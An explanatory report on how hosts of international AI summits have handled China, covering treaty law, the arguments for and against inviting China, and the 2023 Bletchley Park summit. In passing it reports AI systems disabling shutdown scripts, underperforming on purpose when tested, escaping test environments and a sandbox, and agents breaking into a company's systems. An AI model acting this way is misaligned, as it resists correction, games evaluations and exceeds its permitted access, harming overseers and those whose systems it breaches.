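# China at AI governance summits, and what a non-binding summit lets its host do

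## AI summits, non-binding declarations and China's place in them

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The first was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and a different country has led each one since. The series has no underlying treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff, and nothing that governments endorse at a summit is legally binding. Each host has had to decide how to deal with China, a leading developer of AI and a strategic rival of the United States and its allies. The history of the series raises the questions of why a host would invite China despite that rivalry and what such a loose format lets the host do in practice.

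### The summits

Four summits have taken place and a fifth has a date.

| Official name | Host and place | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-host, Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 |
| AI Action Summit | France, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 |
| India AI Impact Summit | India, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 |
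| Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland, Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) |

The New Delhi summit was the longest, at five days on the schedule in The Week's *Switzerland to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Geneva will host in 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). A separate series on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023.

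The summits' official names changed because their subjects did. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, the Bletchley Park summit was about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its prospects. The Seoul summit was about innovation and security, the Paris summit about the economic and social effects of AI, and the New Delhi summit about development and inclusion. Digital Watch attributes these differences to the character of the hosts.

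### What a host decides

Shortly before the Paris summit, an Oxford-led group of researchers, with co-authors at Chinese, European and American institutions, wrote a briefing on how the summits work. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) calls the series "an improvised sequence of summits", and the host does most of the improvising.

The host draws up the guest list, a practice the briefing calls host-driven selection. It can also admit some guests to only part of the summit, which is known as tiered participation. The British government invited 27 countries and the European Union to the first day at Bletchley Park, but only some of them to the leaders' session on the second. The host also picks the theme. The Swiss government chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" ten months ahead, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic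 direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The host's officials draft the declaration and negotiate the wording with the other governments.

The current host shares only one decision, the choice of the next host. In January, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) explained that Switzerland had prepared its bid to host in Geneva in close contact with India and had left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting. The Swiss president then announced the result there.

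A host can use even the summit's name to send a message. A Swiss foreign ministry adviser told ThePrint that the name "Geneva AI Summit" fitted Switzerland's "core values of neutrality" (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026).

Velasco and colleagues list a lack of continuity and a risk of perceived favouritism among the drawbacks of letting the host government choose the guests. Companies and campaign groups also attend, but they do not have the powers of the host or the other governments. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiations and how non-binding commitments are carried out, even where the line between states and other participants looks blurred.

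### Treaties and declarations

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains it, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law and intended to create legal rights and duties. A state becomes bound only through a formal act of consent. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, lists these acts as definitive signature, ratification, acceptance, approval and accession. Parliaments are usually involved at ratification, since many constitutions require a vote before the government may ratify an important treaty. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and the other parties can demand that it stop and make good the damage. They can also suspend their own obligations if the breach is serious enough, and go to an international court if the states concerned have accepted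 its jurisdiction.

Governments endorse a non-binding declaration politically, normally without asking their parliaments. A government that later ignores the text breaks no law. Other governments may complain, embarrass it or leave it off the next guest list, but they have no legal claim against it. Canada's Department of Justice, in *Definitions*, says such texts have only "political or moral force".

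Legislatures sometimes have a limited role in non-binding agreements. Under a 2022 amendment to US law, the Secretary of State must send Congress the text of certain "qualifying non-binding instruments", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. The requirement does not give Congress a vote on the text.

A document called a "declaration" can be legally binding or not, depending on whether the governments meant to bind themselves. The United Nations Treaty Collection gives an example of each. The 1984 Joint Declaration, in which Britain and China agreed on the future of Hong Kong, is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development is a statement of aspirations.

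The International Law Commission, a UN expert body that works on clarifying international law, has been trying to define this test. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. They define a non-legally binding international agreement as a written one between states or international organisations which, "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" under international law, or any other binding legal effects (reproduced in Santalova, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*). Fife (2026), the chair of the drafting committee, explains in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that expressly stating that a text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the governments intended. Without such a statement, a lawyer has to weigh all the indications together, case by case, and may find no common intention. The committee also replaced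 "parties", a term associated with treaties, with "participants".

The words "as such" in the definition matter because a text with no binding force can still have legal uses. It can, for instance, be evidence of how governments understand a treaty they have already joined, and it can have effects under a country's domestic law. The Commission's Chinese member, Xinmin Ma, noted in the debate that such a text can also repeat duties that states already have without adding to them. In its submission, the United States warned against reading much into the label, which establishes only that a text is not a binding agreement. It also listed things that generally need a binding text, including dividing up intellectual property, fixing who pays and giving one country's staff immunity in another. A summit declaration therefore could not by itself set up, for example, a jointly funded inspectorate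 with legal privileges abroad.

A country endorses a declaration by letting its name appear in the list beneath it. Press reports usually say that the country "signed" the declaration, as do Velasco and colleagues when they write about Bletchley Park. The word is harmless as long as nobody confuses this with signing a treaty, which has legal consequences.

### Three ways into a forum

How much power a host has over China's participation depends on how countries get into the forum in the first place.

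The AI summits are by invitation, and China takes part when that year's host invites it. An invitation to one summit does not entitle a country to attend the next.

In other forums, the existing members decide whom to admit, and the host government cannot simply leave a member out. China does not belong to the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, or to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which drew up an early set of AI principles. It joined Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) in 1991 and is also a member of the G20.

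A universal forum, such as the UN General Assembly, is one that every member state attends by right. China has a seat in the Assembly and a permanent one on the Security Council. The host country of a UN meeting does not choose the guests. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, brought together people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

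Governments have used all three routes for AI. Natorski describes how they added it to the agendas of existing bodies and created new forums for AI alone. China belongs to the broadest bodies, where AI is one subject among many or where nearly 200 governments have to agree, but not to several of the smaller, more specialised ones. For example, at the time of the Oxford-led briefing, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes linked the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union, and China was not a member. Velasco and colleagues worried that relying heavily on this network could make China feel excluded from the summits too.

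They also argued that no other forum focused on the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI. If they were right, an invitation in those years mattered a good deal to China, because it was not entitled to a seat at any comparable meeting. Only the host could grant that invitation.

### China's stated position

China published its position two weeks before the first summit. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General with a covering note (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

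China's first main demand is that all states be equally free to build and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The term "social system" is there to cover one-party states, so that a country's form of government does not count against its access to the technology. The demand also includes more say for developing countries in making the rules, and help from richer countries in closing the gap in AI capacity.

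China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Initiative names no country, but these objections appear to be aimed at the United States, which had tightened its controls on the export of advanced AI chips to China the day before Xi spoke.

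China looks to the UN, where it has a seat by right, for rules on AI, but its wording is milder than summaries tend to suggest. It "support[s] discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution for AI, but does not say that governments should discuss AI only there. It objects only to exclusive groups that obstruct others. Nothing in the text prevents China from accepting an invitation to a summit run by a US ally.

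On safety, China calls for testing according to levels of risk, AI that people can trace and keep under human control, and joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised crime. It also says that major powers in particular should be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. Much of this would fit in a Western declaration. China also says that countries supplying AI products abroad should strictly obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to intervene in another state's "social systems and social order". This would fit less easily, depending on whether one reads it as a defence against foreign propaganda or as a defence of censorship, and it is probably both.

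The Initiative has no deadlines, figures or means of checking compliance, so it is better evidence of what China wants from other governments than of what China will do itself. It also gives a host some idea of which drafts China could endorse. China could easily endorse language on development and inclusion, the theme of the New Delhi summit, but a text that singled out authoritarian uses of AI would be harder for it to endorse.

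China's representatives at these meetings come mainly from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Their rank also matters. Velasco and colleagues note that when some countries send a head of government and others send a junior official, this can cause friction and suggest unequal commitment.

### Five steps of participation

News reports often say that China "took part" in a summit or "joined" it. That can mean any of five things, and different governments control them.

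1. Being invited. This is the host's decision, and it shows what the host wanted. An invitation may cover the whole summit or a single session.
2. Attending. Here the choice passes to China, which also decides whom to send. A vice-premier and an embassy official both count as attendance, though they do not carry the same weight.
3. Speaking. The host controls the programme, so a place in the opening session is partly a favour from the host. What the delegate says there is up to China.
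4. Endorsing. China decides whether its name goes under the declaration, and it can do this without having sent anyone senior or having spoken at all. A Chinese company that signs a voluntary pledge at a summit commits itself and not its government.
5. Acting. This means doing something at home or abroad that the declaration calls for, such as passing a rule, funding research or sharing test results. No other government can compel it. It is also the hardest step to establish, because China may adopt a measure that matches a declaration for reasons of its own, and would have adopted it had the summit never met.

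## Reasons for inviting China and reasons against

A host that invites China controls only the first of these five steps and has to guess at the rest. Supporters of an invitation mostly point to what Chinese companies can build, while opponents mostly point to how little they trust the Chinese government. Both sides rely on facts about Chinese AI that have changed a good deal since 2023.

### Chinese models abroad

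The simplest reason to invite China is that several of the world's leading AI developers are Chinese, and only Beijing can give them orders. Most of these developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download such an "open-weight" model, alter it and run it in private.

Chinese AI models are good and many people use them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which within a day overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Both measures probably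 overstate China's position, because the leaderboard covers only coding and many customers of the big American companies buy from them directly rather than through OpenRouter.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports a Silicon Valley consensus that the best Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones. A shortage of computing power is a large part of the reason. US-led export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, and Webster notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users while training the next model. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe an industry working around the shortage through its hardware and open models, among other means.

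A sceptic can cite those six months as a reason not to invite China. If dangerous abilities appear first in American models, the host needs the United States to attend and can invite China later. Chinese experts have told Webster that they, too, expect the Americans to meet any extraordinary danger first, which would give China time to react.

But six months is not long, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a few months behind its American rivals in ability and far behind them in safety. Webster quotes an American and British government analysis which found that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". He adds that Beijing could have stopped these releases and chose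 not to. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Beijing introduced export controls on AI in October, but these did not end open releases. A host might hope to influence whether Beijing allows such releases, a decision no other government can make.

Leaving China out might also move risky work elsewhere instead of reducing it. If the governments at a summit agreed on strict rules for their own developers, customers who disliked the restrictions could quickly switch to a Chinese model. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, turned to a Chinese model after escaped OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An attacker could also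 choose a Chinese model because it is less restricted.

The non-binding summit declarations so far seem to burden developers too little for any customer to leave because of them. The concern about losing customers applies more to the laws that might follow, and it already has political force. President Trump has claimed that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). That claim would be harder to make if China had accepted similar limits and people believed it would keep to them.

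### Whether China shares the worry

An invitation would achieve little if Chinese officials thought severe AI risk was an American pretext, and they sometimes talk as if they do. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". But a day later its spokesman asked for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported.

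China's regulatory documents are more informative. The main one on severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the technical committee TC260 writes under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. In the first edition, published in September 2024, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

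TC260 published the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. By then the committee could cite reports that some models had disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some had deliberately done badly after noticing they were being tested, and others had broken out of a test environment into real systems. The committee also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks. It admits that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open models and that developers cannot then repair every copy. But it makes innovation the first priority and lists other countries' export controls as a risk to AI safety.

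No company has to obey the Framework. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar, called it a yardstick for regulators in an interview republished by a Chinese-language news site (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). China has made more specific demands about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under joint guidelines from May 2026, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) recommends that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks, which suggests that this was not yet mandatory.

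According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that the government had raised AI safety for discussion but had not made up its mind.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) is more sceptical. SCSP, an American group that works on technological competition with China, argues that the Communist Party worries first about losing control of information and social order. It says the Chinese specialists in extreme risks have much less authority than the security and industry ministries. It also points out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and asks whose control President Xi Jinping means when he says that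 AI must stay under human control.

Some of China's most eminent scientists are worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has called for attention to existential risks. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI and so has a motive to collect encouraging remarks.

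Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, went line by line through 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, recorded which risks each one mentioned, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. Some of the strong overlap was also on fairly uncontroversial subjects, such as telling users how a system works.

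China's concern about AI risk looks real, but it ranks below growth and political control. It is probably enough for China to endorse a sentence about loss of control over AI, but it is much weaker evidence that China would hold back a model.

### Contact, rival forums and the host's own gain

Regular contact lets each side learn what the other fears and gives officials someone to call in a crisis. Much of this contact takes place in "Track II" dialogues, where scholars and former officials talk unofficially and report back. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American side attributes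 the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust. The talks helped prepare for the two governments' 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

Scientists hold a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao founded it in 2023 with the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. At the Beijing meeting in 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. At the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, they asked states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports. Bengio (2026) also chairs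 the International AI Safety Report, and China has nominated a member of its advisory panel.

Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, doubts that the Americans have learned much from official contact with China. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), she said that China had used the talks under Biden mainly "to gather information about the United States" and had often sent diplomats with no technical expertise. She still favours talking and would judge China's seriousness by whether it sends technical experts. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, though a host can only ask for them.

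For a country like Britain or South Korea, a summit is one of the few occasions to question a Chinese minister about AI directly. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold an official AI dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, although Yang describes the channel as little more than an open line between two senior officials. Other governments are not part of that arrangement.

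Excluding China could also strengthen the forums it runs itself. In the new Framework, TC260 already names the China-led World AI Cooperation Organisation as a place to work out global rules. But hosts invited China to all or part of every summit from 2023 to 2026, and China built its own organisation anyway. An invitation may matter more to third countries, because a government that can meet both powers at one summit has less need to choose between them. Nobody knows how many would have chosen China's side if it had been excluded, because no host has yet left it out altogether.

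Inviting China can also benefit the host, because a middle power that brings the United States and China to the same summit gains a standing that its own AI industry would not earn it. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) made this case for Britain just before the Bletchley Park summit. Several G7 leaders seemed likely to stay away, and a Chinese delegation would make the event matter more.

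The prestige benefits the host but doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. It can also tempt the host to soften the draft so that an important guest will come. But someone has to invite the participants, and neither Washington nor Beijing would easily be seen as a neutral host. A government that wants the prestige has a reason to take on the work.

### Promises, prestige and secrets

Opponents of inviting China usually begin by arguing that it can't be trusted to keep agreements. When Britain invited China in 2023, the former prime minister Liz Truss objected that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit, according to Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, believes that the gravest risks will require cooperation in the long run, but he rates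 China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low, Hürriyet Daily News reports in *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. The summits have no inspectors who could check whether Truss and McGuire are right. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but does not publish the results.

The same complaint applies to every other government that attends. American laboratories aren't inspected under any summit agreement either, and a change of president was enough to reverse much of US policy on AI safety. Chinese companies are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can test their open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 in August 2026, and the model got around the institute's sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain it. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models or systems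 inside the army and the security services. A promise about published models would therefore be worth more than one about research.

An invitation also confers prestige on a government that its critics accuse of repression at home and espionage abroad. Britain and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using its Claude model to automate part of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". If a declaration praises "safety" without defining it, Beijing can cite the text to justify censorship.

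Supporters of inviting China reply that it already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and gains little respectability from one more conference. The host can also use the programme to limit how much prestige China receives. This is easier with a technical workshop than with a photograph of leaders, which is what most people see.

Another worry is that safety research can help an adversary. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would help someone else repeat it, and test results show a country's rivals what its systems can do. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

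Siddiqui and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. The comparison is imperfect because methods that make an AI model more controllable often make it more useful too, while a lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion bigger. Still, ministers at a summit rarely discuss such methods in detail. For direct talks between the United States and China, MacCarthy and Schonander suggest exchanging technical best practice on a few shared risks and keeping export controls and access to American models off the agenda. A summit host could set similar limits.

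Allies may also speak less freely with a Chinese delegation in the room. Their officials may read prepared statements instead of telling close partners which of their own companies worry them or what their intelligence services have learned about Chinese systems. The usual remedy is to admit China to only some sessions, but the substantive discussion may then move to the smaller sessions, leaving the Chinese delegates with the ceremonial ones. Allies don't depend on the summit for confidential talks, however, because they can also hold them at the G7 or between their AI safety institutes.

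### Breadth against depth

The remaining objection to inviting China is that its presence weakens the summit's declaration. Every additional government can object to the draft, and China has said in advance what it dislikes. The evidence for this objection is limited. AI Safety in China judged that the Paris summit, whose declaration China endorsed, failed to produce the concrete safety protocols of Bletchley Park and Seoul. But China also endorsed the Bletchley declaration, so its endorsement alone cannot explain the difference.

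Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth, the number of states in an agreement, and depth, how far the agreement makes them depart from what they would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require so little of them. Their *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) modelled a group of states that want different amounts of cooperation but must all adopt the same policy, so the reluctant members pull the common level down. It recommended starting with a few keen states and admitting others once they are willing to accept something close to the existing level. For AI, this would mean agreeing a text among like-minded countries first and approaching China afterwards.

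Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the result depends on every state adopting the same policy. If states can make different commitments, a reluctant state can join with a modest one while keener states keep their ambitious ones. Under the Paris climate agreement, for example, each country sets its own emissions target. A summit host could similarly offer a general declaration for everyone and a stricter annex for those who want it.

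An invented example shows how much depends on compliance. Suppose 100 frontier developers each pose one unit of risk, with 70 in like-minded countries, 25 in China and five elsewhere. The host can choose a strict text that covers the 70 in like-minded countries and removes 60% of the risk from each developer that complies, or a weaker text that also covers the 25 in China but removes only 50%.

If all 70 in the like-minded countries comply, the strict text removes 70 × 0.6 = 42 units. The weaker text removes 70 × 0.5 = 35 units there and up to 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 in China. To match the strict text, it must remove at least 7 units in China, which requires 56% of the Chinese developers to comply.

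| Units of risk removed (invented figures) | No Chinese developer complies | Half comply | All comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict text, 70 developers | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Weaker text, 95 developers | 35 | 41.25 | 47.5 |
| Strict text for the 70, weaker text for the 25 | 42 | 48.25 | 54.5 |

Truss's assumption that China would keep no promises corresponds to the first column, where the strict text removes more units than the weaker one. But that result also assumes that every like-minded developer complies. If only 80% kept to the strict text, it would remove 33.6 units. The weaker text would then remove more, even with no compliance from China, provided that all 70 like-minded developers followed its easier terms.

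However, if the broad text removed less than about 44% of each developer's risk, it would reduce total risk less than a fully observed strict text, even if all 95 developers complied. A developer counts as complying here only if it does something because of the text.

Gilligan's arrangement, in the last row of the table, is never worse than the strict text alone. It works only if the 70 accept heavier duties than their Chinese competitors, which American opponents of regulation say they will not do.

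## Bletchley Park, 2023: China invited to part of the summit

The British government ran the first summit roughly as Gilligan's work would suggest. It offered a general declaration to every government that came, including China, and kept a second text, on testing AI models, for allies and a few other friendly governments. It did so under pressure from allies uneasy about China and from members of the governing Conservative Party who did not want China there.

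### The invitation

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, but for most of the summer it was unclear whether China would take part. Britain at first suggested that it would invite only "like-minded" governments, according to Air Street Press, an investment firm's blog that argued against including China. Later reports said China would attend "in some capacity" despite objections from the European Union, the United States and Japan. By 24 August, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times had covered the disagreement with Japan in *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023). These accounts are second-hand, and both publications had reasons to play up a quarrel between Britain and its allies.

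A spying case then made the invitation harder to defend at home. News broke in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher earlier in the year on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. Some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to formally classify China as a "threat". Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge", HuffPost UK reported. Beijing called the spying allegation "malicious slander", and China Daily (2023), another state newspaper, complained that Britain was "flip-flopping" over the invitation under pressure from Washington and from its own hawks.

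James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation on 19 September. He said that Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". He also tied the decision to the government's general China policy of protecting British institutions, aligning with partners and engaging where it suited the national interest. Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that Sunak's representatives were still working out the "precise nature" of China's participation.

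Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, was blunter about the limits: "We're not going to invite China to every single part of the summit." He added that British officials would be open about Chinese practices they considered unacceptable. The article that quotes him, *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China’s invitation to AI summit*, links the partial invitation to hesitation in the United States and other allied countries. Little public evidence goes further toward showing that the allies shaped the summit's design.

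### Sunak's defence and his critics

Sunak gave his fullest defence of inviting China a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but answered that no strategy would be serious without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, wrote that the conversation had to include countries "with whom we have profound differences", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*. At the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, compared AI to climate change, where countries that act alone do not achieve enough.

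Liz Truss wrote to Sunak on the day of his speech and asked him to reconsider the invitation. She doubted that China would keep to any agreement and argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". Her letter, which appears in City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, also cited the 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. Oliver Dowden, who made that decision as digital secretary, was now Sunak's deputy, and Truss thought the same reasoning should have ruled out inviting China.

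Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had also pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started. Both men's remarks come from Forrest and Devlin (2023), *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*.

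Sunak and Truss were making separate points about China, and both could be right. If so, Britain needed an agreement with China but could not rely on the one it got.

China accepted the invitation, but Sunak admitted that he could not be completely certain it would attend. Dowden expected the Chinese to come but said that "you wait and see who actually turns up at these events". Two days before the summit, Chatham House thought China was leaving room for a last-minute withdrawal, particularly after the United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October. This uncertainty gave Beijing some power over its host, because a withdrawal would have embarrassed the prime minister, who had just used up political goodwill by inviting China.

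### Two days, two guest lists

The venue was small, and Clifford said the organisers wanted a focused meeting of about 100 people. Around 150 came. The first day, 1 November, was for all delegates. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it opened with remarks from Donelan and from "nations at the frontier of AI development". The delegates then split into eight roundtables. Four covered the risks of misuse, sudden leaps in ability, loss of control and harm to society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

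Besides China's ministerial delegation, the guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. Yi Zeng of the Academy chaired the roundtable on sudden leaps in ability. Britain could have chosen a chair from an allied country, so this was a small courtesy to China as well as a sensible choice of expert.

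On the second day, Sunak met a much smaller group. According to the advance list in The National (2023), the first session, on priorities for the next five years, was for senior representatives of the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. Leading AI companies joined for the second session.

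This group agreed the statement on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside testers evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. They planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be used, if it was safe to do so. They also planned to exchange staff and develop common testing methods. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, which it launched at the summit.

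The statement was no more binding than the previous day's declaration. Governments would "plan to" do these things, and would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". But the statement dealt with test results and national security, the subjects on which a host has most reason to worry about a rival taking part. The governments also wrote that they would work with others that had "aligned interests", which in practice let them choose their partners.

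| Text | Who agreed to it | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed | A common description of the risks and a general promise to cooperate |
| Statement on a scientific report, 2 November | 29 countries and the EU | Supported | An international report on frontier AI, with an advisory panel |
| Safety testing statement, 2 November | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Not included | Plans for governments and companies to test frontier models together |

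The testing statement covered no Chinese developer, even though Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list. This omission mattered fairly little in 2023. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology, said at the time that ErnieBot, the chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, sometimes did worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). An arrangement with the same gap would leave out much more today.

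### Where China was on the second day

Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day. On that day, China was missing from the official handshakes, the group photograph and Britain's list of "like-minded" participants. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China, he said only that he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

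The next day China's science ministry gave a different account, telling Reuters that Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who led the delegation, had been present on the second day (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023). Reuters called the occasion a "top-level ministerial meeting". A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries' participation, and the Chinese ministry told reporters to ask the British about the arrangements.

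The two accounts are compatible because there were at least two meetings. Under the programme Britain published in October, Sunak was to convene his small group while Donelan would "in parallel" reconvene her international counterparts to agree next steps. The ministers at Donelan's meeting discussed the planned scientific report and the need for countries to nominate people to its advisory panel, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Britain lists China among the countries that agreed that day to support the report.

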